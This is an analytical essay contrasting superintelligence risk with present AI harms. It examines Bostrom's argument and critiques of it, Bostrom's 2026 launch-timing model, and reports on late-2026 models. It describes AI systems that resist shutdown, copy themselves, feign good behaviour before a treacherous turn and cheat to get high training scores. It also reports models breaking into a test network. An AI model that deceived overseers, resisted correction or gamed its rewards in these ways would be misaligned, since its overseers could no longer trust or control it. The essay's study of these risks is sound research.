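# Catastrophe from superintelligence and the risks of weak AI compared

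## Superintelligence and weak AI as two subjects of worry

The public has two main worries about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that a future machine, far cleverer than any person, could end humanity. The other is the damage that AI systems in ordinary use do now. The stock example of the future danger is a thought experiment in which a machine with the trivial goal of making paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips. The stock example of present damage is a program that courts have used to score how likely defendants are to commit another crime, and that was twice as likely to flag Black people wrongly. Robert Hart, a writer on the politics of science, used both examples in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*.

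*Weak AI*, also called narrow AI, is a system for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as scoring defendants or matching faces. *General-purpose AI* is a system that people can use for many tasks. The most familiar example is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain that matters. A machine that outperformed every living mathematician but did nothing else well would not qualify.

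An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of something that permanently and drastically limits humanity's future, so a catastrophe can be existential even if people survive it. *Present harm* is harm that AI systems in use today cause or make easier, such as discrimination, fraud or injury. "Weak" and "superintelligent" describe how capable a system is, "present" describes when a harm happens, and "existential" describes how bad it is. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating capability, timing and severity as one scale.

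Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. It became a New York Times best seller, and Hart credits it with popularizing the word "superintelligence" and lending authority to an idea that many people had regarded as science fiction. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought the warning to a far larger audience. Seth Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Bostrom and technology celebrities such as Musk and Bill Gates had "thrust the issue into the spotlight". The mathematician I. J. Good had already described a machine that could improve itself and leave human intelligence far behind in the mid-1960s.

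### Two camps

The warnings irritated many people who worked on AI. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, named Musk and Bostrom in a 2016 newspaper article and called the talk of superintelligence a distraction from the real problems of the day. Two years later, Baum (2018) named the two sides in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. "Presentists" hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. Baum granted that some experts accept both claims. He also pointed out that the dispute had grown because of the success of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, as well as Bostrom's book and the celebrities. Deep learning fed both worries by putting real products into people's lives and making the grander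 predictions seem more plausible.

Baum explains the disagreement between the two sides by what motivates the futurists. Some want to build a machine with general intelligence, which was the field's founding ambition. Others start from ethics. They reason that if every life counts equally, including future lives, and future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, then whatever could alter the whole course of civilisation matters most. On that view, even a small chance of an AI takeover centuries from now deserves attention. It competes for that attention with nuclear war and global warming, while biased software matters very little.

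According to Baum, presentists tend to be practical people who distrust speculation. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some researchers feared that even discussing such worries would damage their reputations, and others cared about the people whom software was already hurting. Baum found it ironic that the principle that all people count equally leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others to treat it as a minor issue.

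He proposed a different division, between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who care what it does to society. Those in the second group have problems in common, whether they worry about weak AI or superintelligence. In 2016 he gave the example of side effects. A drone that hunts terrorists should not kill civilians, and a superintelligence that trades shares should not attack people.

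Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise called the division into two camps a mistake. They argued that researchers who worry about the distant future should care about current issues, because the research directions, policies and working relationships that form around those issues could shape what happens later. They added that researchers who work on privacy or bias could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

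*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives some support to the claim of common ground. It mapped the concerns and proposed remedies of two research communities, AI ethics (roughly the presentists) and AI safety (roughly the futurists), and reported significant overlap that both underrate. To keep the data manageable, the study had to assume that research belongs to one community or the other, which is part of what is in dispute. Two groups that would gain from each other's work can also still compete for the same grant.

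### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

People in this debate usually call the two worries "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers use these labels inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to careers in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished four things that the labels conflate.

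- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much later.
- Certainty: whether people understand the effects fairly well or are speculating about them.
- Extremity: whether the concern is with effects of any size or particularly with very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and they are not fully independent, since anyone studying the largest possible effects will probably have to accept some speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension between working on extreme effects and working on effects that are certain may be a central cause of the split between the camps.

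Four examples show that a single scale fits badly. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not place these cases themselves, and several entries are debatable.

| Example | When the impact comes | How capable the system is | How certain the impact is | How extreme it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Now, with effects that may last | Weak AI | High: auditors can measure it | Serious for each applicant, wide if many employers use it |
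| An AI-assisted pandemic | Possibly within years | General-purpose AI | Disputed | Very large, conceivably existential |
| Slow loss of human control | Gradually, perhaps over decades | A range, from today's systems upward | Low, and hard to recognise while it happens | Up to existential |
| A superintelligent takeover | Unknown | Superintelligence | Low: the case rests on argument | Existential |

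Only the hiring tool and the takeover resemble the usual clusters, and even they fit loosely. A hiring tool that marks down women is a current system, but its effects could last. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present-day algorithms could lead to irreversible inequality. In the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, a Cambridge research group similarly suggests that algorithmic bias, lost jobs and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists now. That is a conjecture, and much less certain than the bias itself. A takeover is "long-term" only if superintelligence is a long way off. If someone built a superintelligence in five years, the takeover would be near in time but still far beyond the capability of present systems.

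The middle two rows don't fit a division between weak AI that does modest harm and superintelligence that does terrible harm. In an AI-assisted pandemic, a person uses a model to help make or spread a pathogen. The model needs no goals of its own or superhuman intelligence, yet the death toll could be far worse than anything a biased scoring program does. In a slow loss of control, companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back. This could happen without any single system being superintelligent.

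The labels have also caused misunderstandings. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued against Bostrom using survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument does not assume it will come soon, as Bostrom also says in his preface. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagree about how important the problem is and whether anyone can do useful work on it yet, and a survey about dates does not settle either question.

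### AI systems in late 2026

When these authors wrote, existing machines were very far from the ones Bostrom feared. Critics could say, as Hart reported, that AI worked only at specific tasks such as driving or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but AI is no longer so limited.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can also operate a computer much as a person does. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words in its title. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving his personal opinion. Even if he is right, outperforming people at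 most paid work is a lower standard than greatly exceeding them at virtually everything.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. OpenAI rates its own models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it rated this one "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level that it has released to outside users. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the rating. The rating matters because one of the ways Bostrom thought superintelligence might arrive is through machines that speed up the building of better machines.

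The best independent evidence came on 1 December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

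No weak AI, as defined above, does this, least of all with a model that businesses also use for ordinary office work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compares the use of the company's models across 19 kinds of business department, including engineering and marketing.

The same test is poor evidence of superintelligence. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

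The models' abilities are also very uneven. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the released version solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", which seems about right but is far short of "virtually every" domain.

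### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The case for fearing superintelligence rests mainly on argument, since no superintelligence exists to observe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count such work as non-empirical research, which identifies possible harms that others can then look for in real systems. An argument can show that a danger is coherent and expose the assumptions it depends on, but estimating its probability requires further evidence. Testimony from Musk or leading researchers shows that informed people take a danger seriously, which is some reason to look into it, though they may all be relying on the same argument.

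The dispute is mostly about facts rather than values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed debates between opposing experts and found that those over existential risk centre on forecasts and causes, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Evidence could settle such a question, but some of it may arrive too late to help.

The evidence for present harms is more familiar. Auditors can run a system on many cases and show that it errs more often for one group than for another. A public inquiry can use testimony and documents to trace how a program's output led to an official's decision, and how that decision ruined someone's life. Incident records prove that a kind of harm occurs, but they are a bad guide to how often, because victims may not know that an algorithm was involved and nobody is obliged to report most cases.

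Experiments with AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, provide evidence that falls between argument and audit. They can show what a given model does under given conditions, including whether it acts against instructions. Any conclusion about whether a far more capable system would do the same is an inference, and the artificial conditions of many tests weaken it. Incidents outside the laboratory occur under real conditions, but investigators have to reconstruct what happened from logs.

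Whether one worry crowds out the other is a separate question that needs evidence about people and institutions. Opinion surveys record what experts and the public believe about the risks. In a survey experiment, researchers can test whether one worry affects the other by showing a warning of extinction to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then comparing how much the two halves care about discrimination or fraud. A difference would be an effect of the warning, at least for the few minutes that most such studies cover. Editors, funders and legislators work over years and with fixed budgets, so evidence about them has to come from counts of articles, grants, researchers and laws. Those counts can show whether attention to present harms fell as attention to extinction rose, but it is hard to tell from them how much attention present harms would have received if Bostrom had never written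 his book.

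## Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could end humanity

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could end humanity if it is very good at reaching its goal and that goal leaves out people's welfare. The machine need not be conscious or hostile. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended two claims about how intelligence relates to goals. In his 2014 book, he added claims about how fast a machine might improve and how much power it might gain. Together, these claims form a six-step argument.

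1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
2. People find it hard to specify what they really want, and a superintelligence could fulfil its goal in a way that nobody wanted, as the *paperclip maximizer* does.
3. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. This is *instrumental convergence*.
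4. A machine that helps to improve itself could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence very quickly, in a *fast takeoff*.
5. The first superintelligence could then be so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*.
6. Until it had that advantage it would have reason to behave well, so its good behaviour would prove little. The change that follows is the *treacherous turn*.

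Bostrom concluded in the book that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will happen.

### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. A brilliant mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very stupid system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

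The thesis would be false if great intelligence always brought good values, as many people expect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Philosophers have a more careful version of this view. Perhaps there are moral facts that a sufficiently clever mind would discover and that nobody can fully understand without feeling moved to act on them.

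Bostrom answers first with David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without some desire. But he does not want the thesis to depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be superb at planning but lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, and a machine that plans brilliantly is dangerous whether or not it counts as rational.

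These replies work, largely because the thesis claims only that certain minds are possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) pointed out that the defence supposes someone *could* program a superintelligence with stable, overwhelming final goals. The thesis doesn't address whether the methods companies actually use would produce one, and Mitchell may well be right about some superintelligences even if her claim doesn't hold for all of them.

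### Goals that nobody wanted

Bostrom uses the paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns everything into paper clips, to illustrate how a goal can go wrong. Its programming contains no mistake, but the instruction to make as many paper clips as possible leaves out everything else that people care about.

Bostrom argues that asking for a limited number would not necessarily solve the problem. He considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to check better. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximizes its expected success will continue as long as it has nothing better to do. The example depends on that last condition. The agent would stop if it put even a modest value on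 leaving people alone, or counted 99% confidence as good enough.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem will become as serious as Bostrom's argument requires. He grants that designers often reward the wrong thing. One simple agent, which was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But these were very simple systems, and a language model has learned from text about nearly every area of human life. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

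That is a fair reply to the literal paperclip story. A system that can explain why nobody wants the universe turned into paper clips has not misunderstood its instructions in the way the story requires. But its explanation is much weaker evidence about its motives. The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that understands human morality perfectly and does not act on it, and one answer in a conversation shows mostly what the model can say. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training language models, argued that current training produces models that aim at high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his case. If he is right, the problem comes from what training rewards, and models that understand more may just become better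 at cheating.

Thorstad is still right that the degree of misalignment matters. A machine that valued green tea slightly more than people wanted it to would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a machine that gives human survival far too little weight, or that values something else so much that it would accept the loss of humanity to get it.

### The same means for many ends

Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent reach almost any goal, and he uses them to explain why even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might interfere with people.

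A superintelligence with the goal of calculating pi has reason to preserve itself, because it can do more towards that goal if it still exists. It also has reason to keep the goal, since a future version with a different one would stop calculating pi. For software, keeping the goal may matter more than survival, because a program can copy itself and a copy with the same goal will do just as well. Greater intelligence would improve its plans, better technology would let it do more with the resources it had, and more resources would let it do more still. If spacecraft were cheap enough, even distant galaxies would be worth acquiring as raw material for computers and defences.

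All five have exceptions, and Bostrom gives many of them. An agent might change its goal to win the trust of others, or forgo intelligence that takes more resources than it brings in. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom also concedes that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways that nobody fully understands. His conclusion concerns an agent without serious rivals. Such an agent might cooperate with people as long as cooperation served its goal. But if an agent whose goal was to calculate digits of pi came to expect more of them from a world without humans, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

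Thorstad thinks that Bostrom moves too quickly here, and his objection is the most serious one to this step. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

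Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Even if it does, it may stop short of doing great harm. Most people want some money, but few would do great harm to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Bostrom's argument requires that a superintelligence would pursue things that are useful to it regardless of the harm, but Thorstad finds that the argument's defenders mostly argue that those things would be useful.

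Some of them have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which most later theorems build on. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and prove that states with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. In a simplified case, an agent must settle permanently in one of three states, one of which is being shut down, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the states in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on.

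Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than overthrowing humanity, and that an agent that wanted to save the whales would also find power in Turner's sense useful. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. So either designers can easily make dangerous agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will do.

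His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on values drawn at random from all those it might have had. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the greater number of possible crimes doesn't mean that the person avoided crime by luck. Upbringing made some values far more likely than others, as training does for a machine.

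A defender of Bostrom can reply to the bank example that Thorstad does not rob banks because he has other values that count against it, and that Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it lacks those values. Getting rid of people would be no sacrifice to a machine that gave them no weight. This reply is sound for such a machine, but it assumes that one would exist. Instrumental convergence describes what an agent would do if it cared only about pi, and gives no reason to expect an agent of that kind. Bostrom's argument therefore still depends on how far wrong training is likely to go.

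### How fast a machine might improve

In the 2014 book Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a simple relation:

**Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

*Optimization power* is the amount of competent effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further improvement requires. The important question is where the effort comes from.

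In an example with invented numbers, a system has an intelligence score of 100, researchers apply 10 units of effort a year, and each extra point requires 5 units. The score rises by 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points a year and reaches 120 after ten years. With more researchers, the score would rise faster, but still by a constant amount each year.

Now suppose the system does some of the research, supplying half a unit of effort a year for each point of its score. At the start it adds 50 units to the researchers' 10, so the score rises at 60 ÷ 5 = 12 points a year. Each gain increases the effort behind the next, and the score passes 300 in ten years and 860 in twenty. Bostrom used the word *crossover* for the point after which the system's own work contributes most of the improvement. The system in this example starts past that point.

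So far recalcitrance has stayed the same. If it changes as the system improves, the outcome can be very different.

| Who supplies the effort | What happens to recalcitrance | Score after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | Stays at 5 | 120 |
| Researchers and the system | Stays at 5 | 306 |
| Researchers and the system | Rises in proportion to the score | 213 |
| Researchers and the system | Falls as the score rises (halves when the score doubles) | No finite value: the score runs away after about nine years |

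No real quantity becomes infinite, so the assumption in the bottom row must eventually fail. But the table shows that self-improvement alone is not enough for a fast takeoff. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. With constant recalcitrance, the self-improving system in the example needs several years to double its score. For the rise to take days instead, recalcitrance must be very low or fall steeply. Bostrom thought it might well be low around the human level, where a system could quickly move to far more hardware or read an enormous amount of existing text. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

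The premise fails if recalcitrance rises quickly enough. The easy discoveries may come first, and research also needs experiments, chips and electricity, which greater intelligence can't provide instantly. The usual reply is that effort could grow even faster than difficulty, since a developer can run as many copies of a capable system as its computers allow. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research, and thinks that billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything could soon follow (Christiano and Wiblin). That would still be a slower takeoff than the one that lasts an afternoon.

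### A decisive lead, and good behaviour until then

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for complete world domination. Whether one project could get it depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts three days, a project that is three months ahead will have a superintelligence before its nearest rival has anything close, but if it lasts five years, the rival will stay only three months behind throughout. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) judges that it is unclear who is ahead in the present race and that any lead amounts to "a small number of months". This complicates his argument, because with so short a lead, a single machine could become dominant only if the takeoff took weeks or less.

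But several superintelligences would not necessarily be safer than one. They might compete and ignore people, or cooperate against people. Christiano worries about many agents acting together, which does not require one machine to surpass the rest. His version is therefore less vulnerable to the objection, but he has to explain why so many agents would act together.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a reason to doubt that a machine's good behaviour shows it is safe. Suppose a machine has a goal its makers would hate, and understands that they will alter it or switch it off if they find out. While it is weak, its best plan is to be helpful. Once it is too strong for them to stop, its best plan is to pursue its own goal. A developer could watch it behave well for years and be unable to tell it from a machine with good goals. It would also get better at seeming safe as it got cleverer, so its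 record would look most reassuring just before it turned on its makers.

Critics may fairly complain that good behaviour cannot refute this argument, since it is consistent with both safety and danger, but other evidence could. Researchers might learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings, although Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret. They might also catch machines that are clever enough to try deception but not to succeed. The premise is false if either kind of warning comes reliably before the machine is strong, and a slow takeoff would leave more time for both.

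### Could people stop it?

Other critics accept the danger for the sake of argument but say people would prevent it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice a machine wiping them out and turn the computers off. Blake Richards and colleagues added that an AI would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into what they call the *checkpoints for intervention* argument, which holds that humanity must pass several points on the way to disaster and can stop at each one.

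They see little hope of stopping a superintelligence once someone has built it. A mind that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion would expect them to try to switch it off, and would have copied itself elsewhere or made power grids and banks depend on it. Christiano also thinks shutting such systems down is harder than it sounds. Schmidt has since changed his mind about the danger, though he now worries about malicious use.

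This rebuttal assumes a fully capable superintelligence. If takeoff is slow, there will be a long period when machines are dangerous but clumsy, and the off switch may still work then. The dispute over checkpoints therefore depends largely on how fast takeoff will be.

The prospects are better before anyone has built a superintelligence, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that people would have to recognise the danger and then agree to stop. Not building one is good advice, but every developer would have to follow it. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition gives each company a reason to play down the risk. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks and employs one of the paper's authors, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which no leading laboratory joined.

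According to the more modest *argument from human frailty*, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, greedy, malicious or short-sighted. Its supporters say we have good reasons to guard against those failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake in building or controlling a machine counts as frailty, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance. If only particular failings count, somebody has to work out which ones matter, and that may require studying the very scenarios the supporters would set aside. They add that people may be unable to overcome their limits well enough, and might have only one chance with a superintelligence.

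Their reply refutes the claim that such research is unnecessary. It does not address the argument's sensible point that many precautions against ordinary recklessness would also help against a superintelligence. Neither side's argument affects Bostrom's premises, because a superintelligence could still cause a disaster that people could have prevented.

### Bostrom's 2026 case for building it

Bostrom, who is known for the paperclip maximizer, now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

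His paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. The simplest model in it offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, they have about 1,400, unless it kills everyone at once, which happens with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

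(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives about 0.029, so the condition holds whenever *x* is below roughly 97%.

Bostrom gets his rough baseline of 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of 73 years and rounding the result. Strictly, this is not how to calculate the average time people have left, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood. The difference hardly matters here, since the threshold would still be above 96% with a baseline of 50 years.

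The 1,400-year figure matters much more. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate indefinitely, the average person would live about 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or a little over 1,400. Bostrom calls this conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He also considers a superintelligence that extends life by only 20 years. With equal quality of life, the threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% threshold results mostly from assuming that a superintelligence that doesn't kill us will come close to abolishing death.

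The inequality also doesn't show how the years are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that one can read *x* as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Very few people would call that an improvement. Because the inequality is only about average lifespan, using it to decide what risk is acceptable requires an additional moral premise.

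#### When to launch

A choice between now and never is artificial, and most of the paper is about how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the machine safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the basic version of this model, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose that the risk starts at 50%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the optimal wait under the formula is about nine years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If it removes half, the optimal wait is about four years, and the risk at launch is 3%. If it removes only a hundredth, it is optimal to launch at once, at a risk of 50%, because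 waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

That last result follows from the assumptions, but it is hard to accept. Bostrom adds refinements, some of which soften it. The best launch date generally moves later if people value distant years less than near ones, or would turn down a gamble that might double their lifespan or kill them at once. It moves earlier if life after launch would be much better than life now, or if priority goes to the old, the sick and the poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

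Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can study it directly. He therefore favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment.

One part of the model is hard to reconcile with the earlier scenario that made Bostrom famous, in which a machine plans a treacherous turn. To represent safety testing, he assumes that a system with a given probability of causing catastrophe fails each test with that same probability, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly. But a machine planning a treacherous turn would try to pass. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of testing depends on how good the tests are, but in that scenario the model's tests would be least reliable on the most dangerous systems.

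#### What the model leaves out, and his view of pausing

The calculation leaves out future generations. If they count, the loss from extinction is vastly greater than the remaining years of the people now alive, and Bostrom cites his own 2003 work as showing that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had planned to analyse that view too, but had put it aside for length and might never get to it. He warned that other important factors would also affect the best date.

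The simple model also omits futures in which people survive but are miserable, and futures in which the owners of a superintelligence keep the medicine for themselves. It does not account for the wishes of people who would rather not take the gamble.

In the paper, Bostrom is cautious about pausing. He thinks a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress jumps when it resumes. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks government moratoriums carry more risks, and that a worldwide ban might become permanent. He does see a possible use for an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

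Bostrom says that none of this is a policy recommendation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it as one anyway, and that a calculation that sets aside nearly every moral and practical problem would make going faster seem vaguely respectable. A reply in the same discussion granted that the person-affecting view may not be right all things considered, but defended studying it as one part of a more plausible whole. Both points seem fair.

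Bostrom has changed his mind less than the contrast between his earlier and recent work suggests. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading group notes on his 2014 book, already observes that a person-affecting perspective favours developing advanced technology quickly, because it might save people who would otherwise die. In 2026 he still writes of unprecedented risks, including catastrophic misalignment, but he now stresses that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which is a milder emphasis than in the paperclip story.

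### From possibility to probability

The steps of the original argument differ in strength. The orthogonality thesis is hard to deny because it only concerns what is possible in principle. Instrumental convergence is partly a claim about what many agents would be likely to do, and Thorstad has shown that the version Bostrom needs still lacks a good argument. Fast takeoff is an empirical guess about recalcitrance. The argument needs every step to be true, so modest doubts add up. If five steps each have an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the combined chance is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

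Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the risk, because some of the steps aren't necessary. Humanity could lose control to many systems over many years, without a fast takeoff or a single machine in charge. Someone who refutes Bostrom's 2014 scenario has ruled out one route and has to assess the others separately.

Bostrom did establish that intelligence does not guarantee safety. In 2012 he wrote that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share human values or leave human interests alone, and none of the objections above justifies that assumption. The assumption was common, and showing that it was unwarranted was a real achievement. This gives us a reason to investigate the danger, but leaves open whether it is large. Christiano, who has worked on the technical problem for years, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers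 build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Thorstad, who has spent years studying the arguments, thinks that the leading ones fail. Neither *Superintelligence* nor the 2026 paper can settle their disagreement. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom's model takes the probability of catastrophe as an assumption, and he tries values from 1% to 99%.

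## Musk's warnings and the safety record of his companies' AI products

Bostrom treats the probability of catastrophe as an open question, but in March 2025 Elon Musk estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10 to 20%. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs one of its competitors, so he probably knows the subject. His estimate is still testimony, and its value depends on how he arrived at it and whether he would have said the same thing if the danger were small.

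### A decade of warnings

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* lists another comparison with nuclear weapons in 2018, followed by the 2025 estimate.

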